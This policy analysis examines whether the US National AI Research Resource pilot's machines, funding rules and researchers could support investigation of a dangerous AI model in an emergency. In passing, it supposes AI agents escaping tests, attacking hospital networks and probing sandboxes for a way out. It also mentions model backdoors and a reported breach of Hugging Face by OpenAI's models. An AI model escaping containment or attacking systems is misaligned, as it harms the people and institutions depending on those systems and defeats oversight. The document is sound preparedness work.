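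| Microsoft: $20 million of cloud credits | About 2,800 GPUs | On offer in January 2026 |
| Voltage Park: one million GPU-hours | About 1,390 GPUs | On offer in January 2026 |
| EleutherAI: 100,000 GPU-hours | About 140 GPUs | Meant for training one scientific model |
| Cerebras: up to four exaflops | Unknown, because NSF gives no duration | On offer in January 2026 |

An exaflop is a unit of computing speed equal to 1,000 petaflops, so Cerebras's offer did not specify a total amount of work. The company's hardware also differs from ordinary GPUs, so investigators might lose days adapting a model to it.

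The table shows the original pledges, and researchers have already spent some of them. Bates described a University of Michigan team that used Nvidia's and Microsoft's clouds, along with OpenAI's models, to look for energy storage materials. NSF doesn't appear to publish what remains of each pledge, and none of these companies seems to have announced a renewal. Atkins and colleagues didn't list Voltage Park among the partners in June 2026, though it may still be one. An emergency planner probably shouldn't count on any company's pledge until that company confirms how much is left.

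### Running a trillion-parameter model

Suppose officials are worried about a downloadable model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Mistral Large 4 is this size, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). If each parameter takes one byte, the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes, and investigators would need at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model.

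They would also need working memory for the text that the model reads and writes. Sixteen GPUs would leave 280 gigabytes for this. Horizon's GPUs have more memory, almost 200 gigabytes each, and come four to a server, according to TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026). One server is too small for the model at this precision, but two, with eight GPUs in total, would hold it and leave nearly 600 gigabytes free.

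| System | GPUs | Copies of the model it could run at once |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 4,000 | 500 |
| Vista (without its new rack) | 608 | 38 |
| DeltaAI | 456 | 28 |
| Expanse | 136 | 8 |
| Bridges-2 | 80 | 5 |
| Anvil | 80 | 5 |

Any of these systems could run a few copies of the model, enough to confirm a report that it gives dangerous advice. Finding a rare fault takes more computing. A search of 30,000 one-hour runs would have to keep about 180 going at once to finish in a week. If each copy handled one run at a time, the five smaller systems could run only 84 at once, so they would need about two weeks even if they did nothing else. Horizon could finish in a week using 1,440 GPUs, or 36% of the machine.

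This estimate is close to the worst case, because one copy of a model can usually answer several requests at once. If each copy handled ten runs, 18 copies would be enough. They would need 144 GPUs on Horizon or 288 on Vista, and a single university center could manage the whole search. Investigators might not know which estimate was closer until they loaded the model and tried it.

The work grows quickly if people have modified the model. Running the same search on 20 versions in one week, at ten runs per copy, would take 2,880 of Horizon's GPUs. Officials would do better to test the most widely used versions first.

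TACC's ordinary rules would hinder the search slightly. A single job on Horizon can use at most 256 GPU servers, enough for 128 copies, and can run for no more than 48 hours. Investigators could split the search into several jobs and restart them, or staff could raise the limits. TACC may also delete files from Horizon's main temporary storage if nobody has used them for ten days, so investigators would have to save their evidence elsewhere.

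### Work that is too big, and models nobody can download

Retraining a frontier model from scratch would take too long in an emergency. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, a rough marker for the largest models of that time. At its advertised speed for this type of work, 20 exaflops, Horizon would need 58 days to perform 10^26 operations. Training runs usually reach less than half of the advertised speed, so four months or more is a better estimate. Today's leading models probably took much more computing than that to train.

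Shorter training jobs are more realistic. Testers can check whether a proposed fix survives tampering by training the repaired model briefly on harmful examples and seeing whether the dangerous behavior returns. This takes more memory than running the model, but some methods change only a small number of parameters and would probably fit on part of Horizon.

The AI industry has far more computing than any university. Stanzione said that Nvidia's suppliers had been shipping more than 1,000 cabinets of its recent Blackwell GPUs a week. A standard cabinet holds 72 GPUs, so that is at least 72,000 GPUs a week, and Horizon's 4,000 would equal about nine hours of shipments. He also estimated that the four biggest buyers would spend $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. A company could therefore repeat its own tests at a scale that investigators using NAIRR couldn't match. Investigators wouldn't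 need that scale for most crisis analysis, because a few hundred GPUs are enough to check many of a company's findings independently.

More computing would be hard to buy quickly. Stanzione expected a single rack of the newest GPUs to cost $9 million to $10 million in 2027 and to take 9 to 18 months to arrive. Giving Horizon the 20% of extra capacity that the reserve's planners wanted would take 800 GPUs in 200 servers. At his price of $120,000 per server, that would cost $24 million, not including cooling or storage.

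The government could rent GPUs instead. At Amazon's price, 1,024 GPUs would cost about $1.7 million for a week. That is more than a tenth of CAISI's annual budget, but a small amount for the federal government in a serious emergency. NAIRR's machines would therefore be most useful for starting work before anyone had approved the money, or when investigators didn't want to depend on a company's cloud.

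None of these GPUs can run a closed model unless its developer hands over the weights. NAIRR's credits for online access to some closed models would be an unreliable substitute, because the company could withdraw them, close an account or change the model partway through an investigation. If the developer had already shut down the model for safety reasons, the credits would be useless.

### Looking inside an open model

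Researchers can study open models much more closely than closed ones. Northeastern's National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open models loaded, so researchers don't have to run their own copies. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

A researcher writes a short program describing which internal values to read or change. Software called NNsight turns the program into instructions and sends them to a server where the model is already loaded. The server carries out the instructions while the model runs, then returns only the results the researcher asked to save. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers gave a small Llama model the words "The truth is the" and strongly activated three of its neurons. The model continued with a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". In an emergency, researchers could use the same technique to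 look for the parts of a model that produce a dangerous answer and test whether changing them stops it.

Sharing one copy also saves GPUs. If ten teams each loaded a trillion-parameter model on H100s, they would need 160 GPUs. They could share a single copy on 16, although they might have to wait for each other.

NDIF uses NAIRR computing, but Dahan and colleagues did not include it among the resources that NAIRR users can request. Researchers seem to apply directly to NDIF, so an investigator might get access without going through NAIRR's reviews.

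The largest model in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take 810 gigabytes, so a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would need only about a quarter more memory. NDIF also lets users load other models on demand. Its staff might still have to adapt the software to a new model's design, and it would be worth trying this before an emergency.

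Few researchers had practiced on models this large when NDIF began. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 papers on the internals of AI models and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 had studied models that scored below 40% on a common test of general knowledge, well behind the best open models of the time. They attributed this partly to the difficulty of running large models. NDIF has presumably helped since then, but a method that works on a small model may not work on one a hundred times larger.

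### How operators make room on a full machine

Supercomputer centers like to keep their machines busy, partly to justify the cost to their funders. Users submit jobs to a queue, and a program called a scheduler decides when each one starts. *Interactive and Urgent HPC* (Reuther, Arndt and colleagues, 2026) reported that centers commonly use more than 95% of their capacity and that jobs can wait from minutes to weeks. *Web-based volunteer distributed computing for handling time-critical urgent workloads* (2022) describes a simulation stuck in such a queue as "entirely useless" to people fighting a forest fire.

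The least disruptive option is to give urgent jobs priority, so that they start as soon as other jobs finish. This could work quite well on Horizon because no job runs for more than 48 hours. If TACC started no other GPU jobs, all the GPUs would be free within two days without anyone losing work. The 1,440 GPUs for the largest search would be free in about 17 hours if the running jobs ended at evenly spaced times. The investigators could begin sooner, since each copy of the model needs only two servers and they could start copies one by one.

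An operator can also reserve part of a machine for a particular time. Somebody has to know about the work in advance, so reservations are useful for planned experiments and would suit the second week of an investigation better than the first night.

The fastest method is preemption, in which the scheduler interrupts jobs already underway to make room for more urgent ones. Users whose programs save their progress regularly can resume later, while others may lose up to two days of work. Some centers offer cheaper computing or better places in the queue to users who agree to let their jobs be interrupted. Reuther and colleagues found that the computing center in Göttingen, Germany, had begun to look into interruptible jobs but still had few of them and was considering incentives.

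Preemption also takes time. Engineers working on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's SuperCloud systems found that it made urgent jobs take much longer to start than usual, according to *Best of Both Worlds* (2020). They rejected the standard preemption method because their users expected to begin work almost immediately. But investigators who would otherwise wait until the next day could accept the delay.

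Computing centers have less experience with taking over a large part of a machine at short notice. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory combined reservations with interruptible jobs, and *The LBNL Superfacility Project Report* (2022) reported that this worked well at a fairly small scale. The laboratory didn't know whether it would work for jobs needing a significant fraction of the machine. It also had no solution for urgent work without a reservation, such as analyzing data from a nearby exploding star. Using 36% of Horizon without warning would raise both problems.

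Spreading the work over several centers would reduce the burden on each. *Predicting batch queue job wait times for informed scheduling* (2022) describes VESTEC, a system that sends parts of an urgent job to different supercomputers and can move work if one fails. Its developers thought it was unrealistic for any but a few specialized organizations to keep separate machines idle for rare disasters. A search made up of thousands of independent runs would be easy to divide among centers, but a single copy of a large model would have to run in one center because its GPUs constantly exchange data.

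A center can also permanently set aside a small share of its computing time. TACC did this with Frontera. According to its *Getting an Allocation on Frontera*, the center's director could give 5% of the machine to urgent national needs and industry projects. Later rules replaced the fixed share with allocations at the director's discretion, and TACC accepted requests for these at any time. On Horizon, 5% would be 200 GPUs, enough to run 25 copies of the trillion-parameter model. During Horizon's early period, TACC offers only large research allocations, and the types it plans to add don't explicitly include emergencies. NAIRR's managers could ask for such a share now, but that wouldn't settle who has the authority to order its use.

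### What hurricane forecasters do differently

The Texas center already does urgent computing during tropical storms, when it gives emergency access to researchers who predict storm surge, the rise in sea level that wind and waves cause. It has done so for every major storm since Hurricane Ike in 2008, as Dubrow reported in *Frontera on the Front Lines During Record Hurricane Season* (2020).

The National Hurricane Center updates its forecast of a storm's path every six hours. The researchers' system automatically collects the new forecast, calculates how the water will move and sends maps to emergency managers. Maps that arrive after officials' morning briefing are of little use. In 2020, Frontera could run three possible scenarios in an hour, while earlier machines could run one. The team also ran forecasts on other machines in Texas, Louisiana and North Carolina in case one failed.

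Officials can ask for extra scenarios in the middle of a storm. When Hurricane Laura approached in August 2020, they worried that it would push water up the Neches River in Texas and damage levees. According to Gordon Wells, a University of Texas researcher who advises the state on storms, the forecasts gave them confidence that it wouldn't, and they avoided unnecessary evacuations and house-by-house searches. Officials would want a very similar service in an AI emergency, when they would also need an answer to a specific question to make a decision.

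The speed depends on years of preparation. *Hurricane Simulations in High Gear* (Salazar, 2025) describes how Clint Dawson, one of the model's main developers, used to run forecasts by hand and sleep between them. Other researchers automated the process after Hurricane Katrina. Simulations of Hurricane Ike later closely matched the measured water levels, which helped convince officials to trust the model. The team now works with TACC to install the necessary software in advance, and may need priority access and extra servers during major storms.

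Other centers prepare in similar ways. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center says it gave forecasters a dedicated virtual machine on Bridges-2, which they used to test their system in the months before Hurricane Ian in 2022. ACCESS reported that a delay of even a couple of hours would have made their predictions too late. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration started with a small test allocation at TACC and had been running daily flood forecasts on Frontera since April 2021, according to TACC's *When Water Comes In From All Sides* (2022).

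AI investigators would have a harder job than hurricane forecasters, who usually have several days' warning and know roughly how much computing they will need. An AI emergency might begin without warning and involve a model released a week earlier. But investigators could still prepare in many of the same ways. They could install their test programs on Horizon in advance, including versions rebuilt for its Arm processors, which can't directly run software made for Intel chips. They could also load each important new open model soon after its release and run a short practice test. Keeping one trillion-parameter model running on two servers for a day would use 192 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of Horizon's daily GPU capacity.

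## Who could order the switch and whether sensitive material could be handled

No single official can switch all of NAIRR to emergency work. NSF has the most influence over the university machines, the Energy Department controls its own, and each company decides how people may use the credits it gives. They would probably all agree to a request from the White House, as many of the same organizations did in 2020. But their arrangements with NAIRR are for open research, so investigators holding a company's private model weights or details of an unfixed security flaw would need a different kind of agreement and often a different computer.

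### University machines

The program management office writes the NAIRR Pilot's allocation policies, so it could probably create an emergency category with faster reviews without a new law. That would only change how NAIRR hands out the computing time it already has. If investigators needed a third of Horizon for a week, the office would also have to persuade TACC and the NSF officials who fund the machine.

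The centers have a lot of day-to-day control. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of ACCESS, the NSF program through which researchers share many of the same machines, lets a center restrict, suspend or end anyone's access. A director could therefore start making room the same evening. But under federal grant rules, a center needs NSF's written approval to change the objectives or scope of the work NSF is paying for. NSF's *Cooperative Agreement Financial & Administrative Terms and Conditions* (2024) covers this under "Changes in Objectives or Scope". A few days of tests on a small part of a machine might not count as a change of scope, but taking over most of it probably would.

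NSF's solicitation for the operations center warns that only a grants and agreements officer can commit the agency, so a program officer's approval over the phone wouldn't be enough. An organization that commits money or staff before the grants and agreements officer signs does so at its own risk.

The process is slower if another agency is paying. NSF's *Cooperative Agreement Modifications and Supplemental Financial & Administrative Terms and Conditions* (2026) sets the rules for NSF's biggest facilities, which should include Horizon. If CISA wanted to buy a week of tests, TACC would notify NSF in writing and then send CISA a proposal. CISA would sign an agreement with NSF and transfer the money, NSF would keep a share for its own costs, and an NSF officer would amend TACC's award. TACC could ask CISA to pay it directly, but NSF would have to approve that first. TACC would also need NSF's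 written approval for any contract over $250,000 to rent extra GPUs.

The same terms allow outside work only if it fits the scope of the award and doesn't harm NSF-sponsored work. Using spare capacity would meet this condition, but using a third of Horizon would not, unless NSF itself agreed to put the emergency first.

One clause lets NSF approve a whole class of outside proposals in advance, and NSF gives proposals for particular federal agencies' missions as an example. Nobody appears to have asked NSF to do so, but it could use the clause now to preapprove urgent tests requested by CISA or CAISI, which would remove at least one step in an emergency.

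Neither the clause on interagency payments nor the one on outside work has an exception for emergencies. The operations center's solicitation has no clause on emergencies or urgent national needs either, but it quotes NSF's legal mission, which includes "to secure the national defense." NSF's lawyers could use that phrase to argue that emergency work is a proper use of the agency's money. Adding an emergency clause wouldn't be hard, since NSF issued new terms for cooperative agreements in both June and July 2026, according to its *Award Terms and Conditions*. Each version applies to new awards and to existing ones when NSF amends their funding, so the clause would reach the centers gradually as they received more money.

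A university would also want to know who pays if something goes wrong. NSF accepts no liability for damage that a facility causes. It will reimburse some claims by outsiders that insurance doesn't cover, even if the facility was negligent, but only when the damage arises from work under the award. If an agent escaped from a test on Horizon and damaged a hospital's network, the university could end up in a dispute over whether the test was part of its award. It would be sensible to agree in writing, before the test began, that it was.

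### Energy Department machines and donated credits

The Energy Department owns its supercomputers, so the chain of command is shorter. In 2020 its under secretary for science told two of the department's offices to organize its part of the COVID-19 consortium. Even so, the consortium's organizers regretted not having permissions ready, and officials at the 2024 exercise on a computing reserve had similar concerns. In notes reproduced by Cohen and Patel, the officials asked for authority to move emergency jobs ahead of other work. They also asked for the governing documents of shared research facilities to be amended to make clear that their mission includes emergency response. The department could presumably make most of those changes itself.

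Donated credits are the least dependable. None of the contributions NSF lists covers emergencies, and several are for one narrow purpose. OpenAI's credits for research on safety and evaluations would suit tests of a dangerous model fairly well, but Anthropic's offer to climate researchers wouldn't. There is also no common contract to amend, so in an emergency officials would have to ask each company separately. The expectations, duration and review times in NAIRR's Deep Partnerships differ by company, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025).

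### Agencies can already apply

Federal agencies such as CAISI and CISA don't need special powers to get some computing from NAIRR, because they could already apply the way a university group does. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page and Microsoft's page about its donation both list federal agencies as eligible, although individual machines may have stricter rules.

The normal queue is much too slow once an emergency starts, so an agency would have to apply beforehand. Allocations last up to 12 months, and the NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals gave priority to testing and evaluating AI systems, which is CAISI's main job. The wording of the application would matter, because ACCESS users may only do work that fits the goals of their approved project, and NAIRR projects on the same machines probably face a similar limit. An allocation for "testing newly released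 open-weight models for dangerous abilities" would be more useful than one for improving a particular benchmark, because it would already cover much of what officials needed if one of those models turned out to be dangerous.

This is probably the cheapest preparation available to CAISI. Its staff would get accounts, installed software and some practice, without any change in the law. The main drawback is that NAIRR would expect them to publish the results.

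### The laws that officials named in 2024

At the 2024 exercise, officials listed laws and grants that might help in a crisis, but Cohen and Patel didn't report any analysis of how these would apply to NAIRR. Four of these laws and grants are worth examining.

Under the Stafford Act, the basis for most federal disaster response, the Federal Emergency Management Agency can assign tasks to other agencies once the president declares an emergency. The president normally waits for a governor to ask, but doesn't have to when the emergency is mainly a federal responsibility, as it could well be if an AI agent were attacking systems in many states. The government could then assign the Energy Department's computers and experts to help. It couldn't take over a university's or a company's machines under this law, although the president could direct NSF to use whatever influence it has over the university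 centers. The Act is also meant to protect lives, property and public safety, so it would fit an agent that had shut down hospitals much better than a newly found weakness in encryption that nobody was yet exploiting.

The Economy Act lets one federal agency buy services from another. CISA could pay the Energy Department for time on a supercomputer, or send NSF money for a university center. Both agencies have to agree, so CISA couldn't use the Act to compel a reluctant owner. The buyer must also conclude that a commercial supplier couldn't do the work as conveniently or cheaply. That might be hard to justify when anyone can rent GPUs from Amazon by the hour, but it would be easier for evidence that shouldn't be on a company's cloud. Agreements between agencies can take a long time to arrange, so the Act would be most useful if the agencies signed an agreement before they needed it.

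The Defense Production Act is the only one of the four that can compel a company to help. The president can require a business to accept a government order and fill it before its other orders if the order is necessary for national defense, which by law includes protecting critical infrastructure. The government could use this to get far more computing from Microsoft or Amazon than either has donated to NAIRR, though it would have to pay. The power is better suited to companies that sell computing than to universities that mostly give it away. It is much less clear that the Act would cover a closed model's weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Act to make companies report their largest training runs, but a demand for the weights would go much further and probably end up in court. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, so officials would have to check that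 the power they wanted was still in force.

NSF's rapid-response grants, known as RAPID, could pay for people's time, which a NAIRR allocation doesn't. The officials also named EAGER grants, which fund early, exploratory research. According to one note from the exercise, the two programs allow "immediate travel, use, and access," but the Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health* puts their response times at weeks. That would be too late for the first night after an agent escaped, but soon enough to bring in interpretability researchers to find out why it happened. The federation noted that a US research committee in the Second World War kept its reviews to one week, so NSF could perhaps go faster.

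A grant wouldn't include a supercomputer, and it pays for research that scientists have proposed, so officials couldn't use it to order an answer to their own question within days. NSF's *Proposal Preparation Instructions* treat both kinds of grant as separate types of proposal. R&D World reported that NSF is replacing the guide that contains these instructions, and that the agency estimates a proposal takes 120 hours of work. The rewrite is a good time to add a shorter form for emergencies.

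The four tools would work better together than alone. In the first days, the government could use Energy Department machines under an agreement it had already signed, or rent GPUs, while NSF prepared grants for academics who would join later. None of the tools would let an official seize a university's supercomputer overnight. That may not matter much, since the universities volunteered quickly in 2020, but secrecy is harder to arrange on short notice.

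### How firm the openness rule is

The rule that NAIRR results must be publishable causes problems as early as the application. The NAIRR Pilot tells applicants to leave out proprietary information because staff from several sites will read the request. An investigator who described an unpatched flaw in enough detail to justify the computing would be disclosing it to all of those staff.

The COVID-19 consortium had the same rule because it combined public and private machines without formal agreements. Brase and colleagues thought the rule had probably made the consortium less useful, especially to companies developing treatments, and recommended a "lightweight framework" for proprietary work next time. Their explanation is encouraging because changing the contracts would be easier than changing the computers.

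NAIRR's rule likewise applies only to its own projects, not to all work on the machines. The pilot instructs researchers who expect to produce commercially valuable inventions to make their own arrangements with a computing center that can accommodate them. An agency could do the same for a secret investigation, using the route for outside work at NSF's facilities. It would have to pay, and it would be using a machine in NAIRR's network without a NAIRR allocation.

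The rule also leaves a little room for delay. Applicants must state where and when they plan to publish, so a team could propose waiting until a company had fixed a flaw. Under Columbia University's guide, teams make their products public "to the extent possible," so a three-month delay might be acceptable. But a team that had confirmed that a model gave working instructions for a biological weapon could never publish the evidence, only the finding that the model was dangerous.

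### What NAIRR Secure protects

In practice, NAIRR Secure mostly supports research on health records, and NSF and its partners did not design it for AI emergencies.

Columbia University lists its main methods as data enclaves, secure computers and privacy-preserving tools. A data enclave is a closed system where approved researchers can analyze data without taking copies away. The tools include software from the health data company Datavant that matches a patient's records across databases while protecting the patient's privacy. Datavant valued its contribution at $2.6 million. The data analysis company Palantir offered access to its platforms at the National Institutes of Health.

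The pilot was supposed to assemble examples of such systems and work out what a permanent version would need. NSF still describes the work as "exploring" them, and the pilot has no large, secure GPU cluster.

| Material | What would protect it | Fit with NAIRR Secure |
|---|---|---|
| Incident logs | Control over who reads them and what leaves the system | Fairly good |
| Private model weights | Defenses against professional thieves, around many GPUs | Poor |
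| Unpatched flaws | A short list of trusted people and no early publication | Partial |

Logs are the best match for an enclave because, like medical records, they might contain private information, such as customers' conversations or passwords. An enclave would let a CISA analyst and a university researcher search the same copy without removing it. Approvals would have to be much faster than medical researchers are used to. If logs came under a rule like that of the National Institutes of Health, which needs emergency authority to open its restricted data, investigators could lose several days.

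Model weights are a much worse match. Software that hides patients' identities doesn't protect weights, and anyone who copies them has the whole model. Foreign intelligence services would very much want a leading company's weights, and a university enclave built for medical research is unlikely to stop them. The enclave would also need enough GPUs inside its protected area to run the model.

If a model's weights have leaked, the right precautions depend on who has them. Once anyone can download the model, guarding the investigators' copy achieves little, and the sensitive material is what they discover with it. If the thieves have not released the weights, putting a copy at a university gives others another chance to steal them. It would be safer to keep that copy on the Energy Department's restricted machines or in the developer's own building.

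A description of an unpatched flaw may fit in a few pages and need hardly any computing. An enclave could store it adequately, but limiting the number of people who know about it matters more. If the government classified the flaw, only people with security clearances could work on it, and only on systems approved for classified work. None of NAIRR's machines appears to have that approval.

Since 2022, *42 U.S.C. § 19038* has required NSF to plan, with the Director of National Intelligence, for NSF-supported research that may involve classified or sensitive but unclassified information. The plan must also cover giving people on NSF awards access to such information. This might make it easier to bring a few academics into a secret investigation, but it doesn't provide them with a secure computer.

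### When the company under investigation is also a contributor

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all contribute to NAIRR, so the developer of a failing model has a good chance of being a NAIRR partner. The victim may also be a partner. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models breached in 2026, had offered NAIRR users 100 computing grants.

A company could affect an investigation without doing anything improper. Its representative on NAIRR's matching committee could learn about the investigation from a request for computing, unless the applicants had asked to keep the request from private partners. The company could also let its credits run out. Researchers may have a conflict of interest, because some of the academics best able to test OpenAI's models may depend on OpenAI's credits for their other work. The operations center's staff would also be in an awkward position, since part of their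 job is to work with the companies that give NAIRR computing.

Testing a model outside its developer's own computers wouldn't always remove the conflict of interest. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. A test of an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud would still run on the computers of a company that loses money if the result is bad. Using a competitor's cloud would raise the suspicion that the host would benefit from a bad result.

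NAIRR is better placed than the COVID-19 consortium was to decide whether to investigate a company. Companies held half of the ten seats on the consortium's executive board, including the chair, and the board had the final say on everything. This was fine when the subject was a virus, but such a board could hardly decide whether to investigate one of its own members. The NAIRR Pilot's steering committee consists only of federal agencies, and companies can give feedback through a forum but have no vote.

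Still, shutting out the developer of a closed model would often be a mistake. Its engineers know which explanations to check first and could save outsiders days of work, and only the developer can fix the model for all its users.

The better approach is to take the company's help without letting it judge the result. In US air crash investigations, the manufacturer supplies engineers and data, but the National Transportation Safety Board decides what caused the accident. In an AI emergency, CISA or CAISI could choose the investigators and ask them to disclose any credits or grants from the company. The company could check a draft for factual errors and for details that would help attackers, but couldn't stop the agency from releasing the findings. One official at the 2024 exercise asked who would be the "honest broker" for other people's data. A federal agency that doesn't need the company's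 donations would be a more natural choice for that role than NAIRR.

In the first two days, officials would probably have to rely on the developer's account, because nobody else would know enough to contradict it. They could insist that the developer preserve the logs, and the following week they could repeat the most important tests independently.

The independent tests of a closed model would have to run somewhere that both sides accepted. OpenAI is unlikely to send its weights to Google's cloud, even in an emergency. It might send them to a national laboratory, or let government investigators work on isolated machines in its own building. A university center would be neutral enough, but few companies would trust it with their most valuable files until it had much stronger security than NAIRR now requires.

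## Whether the resource could supply the right experts

Wherever the tests ran, somebody would have to design them and judge the results. NAIRR brings together three groups who might help: staff at the computing centers, experts lent by companies and agencies, and the researchers who use the machines. They all support or carry out research now, and NAIRR doesn't seem to have asked any of them to be available in an emergency. Each group could do only part of the work.

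### Staff at the computing centers

The people who run the machines would probably be the easiest to reach, because helping users is already their job. Bruch listed the leaders of the operations center, several of whom have practical backgrounds. For example, Mahidhar Tatineni directs user services at San Diego, and Maytal Dahan is in charge of the software people use to access the Texas center's machines. The pilot also scheduled four online help sessions in spring 2026 and opened a Slack workspace for users, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities*.

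In an emergency, these staff could load a model on an unfamiliar machine, split a large search into jobs that fit the center's limits, and save the results before the system deleted them. They generally couldn't judge whether a model's advice about a virus was dangerous or explain why an agent had not followed its instructions.

Since January 2026 the pilot has also offered "sandboxes", isolated environments where people can experiment away from the main production systems. Security specialists would need to test a sandbox before anyone used it to work on an escaped agent, because containing an agent that is looking for a way out is much harder than keeping experiments away from other users' work.

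### Experts lent by partners

Companies mostly lend people to help researchers use the companies' own products. According to NSF, Nvidia's cloud offer included technical specialists, AMD offered support for programs running on its hardware, and Intel offered training on its servers. When Voltage Park joined, NSF wrote that the company's staff would help the pilot match researchers with suitable machines. A vendor's specialist could save investigators a day or two if a model ran badly on a particular chip. But NSF lists only what the companies promised, and doesn't appear to publish how many hours of help each partner has given.

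A few offers are closer to what crisis analysis needs. MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI benchmarks, offered a platform for testing AI systems, and IBM offered expertise to go with its safety datasets. NIST's knowledge of testing is also relevant, but officials can already get it through CAISI, without NAIRR.

Some partners have worked with researchers for months. Red Hat Research's *NSF NAIRR Deep Partnership Program Projects* describes how IBM, Red Hat and the Mass Open Cloud, an academic cloud service, began developing software and running experiments with eight university teams in December 2025. OpenMined worked with Concordia University Wisconsin to predict which students would stay enrolled, using records protected by a federal privacy law from several institutions. Investigators would face a similar problem with a company's logs, and CAISI already has a research agreement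 with OpenMined. But OpenMined's *Two Years In* describes the enrollment work as a project from the pilot's first year that finished late in the second. Investigators would therefore need the software and agreements in place before an emergency.

Other partnerships would be of little use. In 2025 Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in cloud credits for drug discovery, new materials and chip design, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*. The chip-design work was supposed to involve trustworthy AI agents, but in the other two fields Microsoft's engineers would be getting to know chemists and materials scientists. Any partner's expert might also have to step aside if an investigation concerned their employer or a competitor.

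### How many researchers study AI failures

The researchers are the group most likely to include people who can find out why a model misbehaved. NAIRR posts its awards online, but NSF doesn't appear to publish a breakdown by subject. Three shorter lists from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of the subjects: the five projects that NSF featured for the program's second anniversary, the 12 on the pilot's home page around the end of April 2026, and the eight that IBM and its partners chose, which appear in AI Alliance's *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program*. The table classifies the projects using their titles and any short descriptions, as of December 5, 2026.

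| List | AI safety, security, evaluation or interpretability | Other work on AI methods | AI applied to other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-anniversary projects | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Pilot's home page | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| IBM's partnership | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Total, with one repeated project counted once | 6 | 7 | 11 |

Only three of the six projects in the first column are a clear match: the Lafayette team's work on malicious code, Northeastern's National Deep Inference Fabric, and a Boston University project on interpreting models that handle both text and images. The other three are about whether AI can untie knots, how to make AI agents more reliable, and how well language models test software. The relevant share is therefore between one in eight and one in four. If that share were the same across NAIRR's roughly 800 research projects, 100 to 200 would be relevant.

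That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. NSF and the pilot chose projects that would interest the public, and IBM presumably chose ones that suited its own software. The featured projects also change. Longterm Wiki's *NSF National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* has a copy of the home page from March 20, 2026. The projects featured then included the Lafayette project and a University of Washington project on "backdoors", hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Neither was among the 12 featured about six weeks later. Someone could produce a much better count by spending a few days reading the abstracts of all the awards.

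The share was probably higher at the beginning. The program first concentrated on five areas, including testing AI systems, making them easier to interpret and protecting them from attack (Drexel University's *Drexel Researchers Selected for Federal AI Research Pilot Program*). The first 35 projects, announced in May 2024, included work on AI safety and deepfake detection, but also on medical diagnosis (DOE's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024)). Under an early version of the rules, projects were expected to finish within six months (NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*). Many of the most relevant teams may therefore have stopped using NAIRR long ago, and some of their members will have changed jobs.

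### What some of them have done

Researchers at the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute used NAIRR to build Hubble, an open-source tool for studying how and why language models memorize their training data. A model that repeats this data word for word can reveal copyrighted text or personal information. The pilot announced in April 2026 that the journal *Science* had featured the work.

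This expertise could help when an open-weight model gives instructions for a weapon. Investigators would want to know whether the model was repeating a document from its training data or had worked out the instructions itself. If it was repeating a public document, a determined person might have found the instructions without it, whereas a model that had worked them out might be able to do the same for other weapons.

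Researchers at Cornell University built KnotGym, a simulated environment in which AI models look at pictures of ropes and try to untie or rearrange them. The models did well at simple untying but got worse as the knots became more complex, according to results the team presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The method could be useful in an AI emergency, when officials would often need to know how hard a task a model can complete before it fails. The team has practice in building tests that measure this.

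Other relevant work has only recently begun. In February 2026, Ahmed Imteaj's team at Florida Atlantic University received 10,000 GPU-hours on Purdue's Anvil machine (Nussbaum, 2026, *Dr. Ahmed Imteaj Awarded NSF NAIRR Pilot Grant*). The team wants models that interpret images to be harder to fool and less likely to invent things.

If the team hadn't spent any of this award, it could on its own use the 10,000 GPU-hours to keep a trillion-parameter model running on 16 GPUs for 26 days. Doing ten one-hour runs at a time, it could complete 6,250 runs and would have a 46% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

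### What NAIRR's records could provide

NAIRR already has much of the information needed for a call-out list of experts whom officials could contact in an emergency. The pilot publishes each project's title, abstract, lead researcher and institution, and it has a record of which machine each team used. It also puts the lead researchers on a mailing list. Under its early rules, the pilot asked them for progress updates after one month and three months, then a final report, so the staff should know which of those early projects worked. An official who needed someone to check a model for backdoors could find several candidates in an afternoon.

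The pilot also relies on volunteers to review proposals. They have shown that they are willing to give up some time, and they are used to judging whether a technical plan makes sense. In an emergency, they could compare plans for testing a model while others ran the tests.

The published records name only the lead researcher, who is often a professor, but a doctoral student who has since graduated may have written the test software. A useful list would have to include such people and record what each can do, which a project abstract may not make clear.

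### What is missing from the list

Nobody on the list has agreed to be called. This would be the easiest gap to close, because the pilot could email its existing lead researchers and add a question to the application form. If one in five leaders of the 100 to 200 relevant projects agreed, officials would have 20 to 40 names. Even a dozen of the right people would be a great help in the first days.

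Some of the experts would be teaching, traveling or busy with a deadline when they were needed. The operations center could send a test message twice a year, remove anyone who didn't answer, and try to have at least three people for each important skill. It would also need their phone numbers, because an email sent on a Friday night might go unread until Monday.

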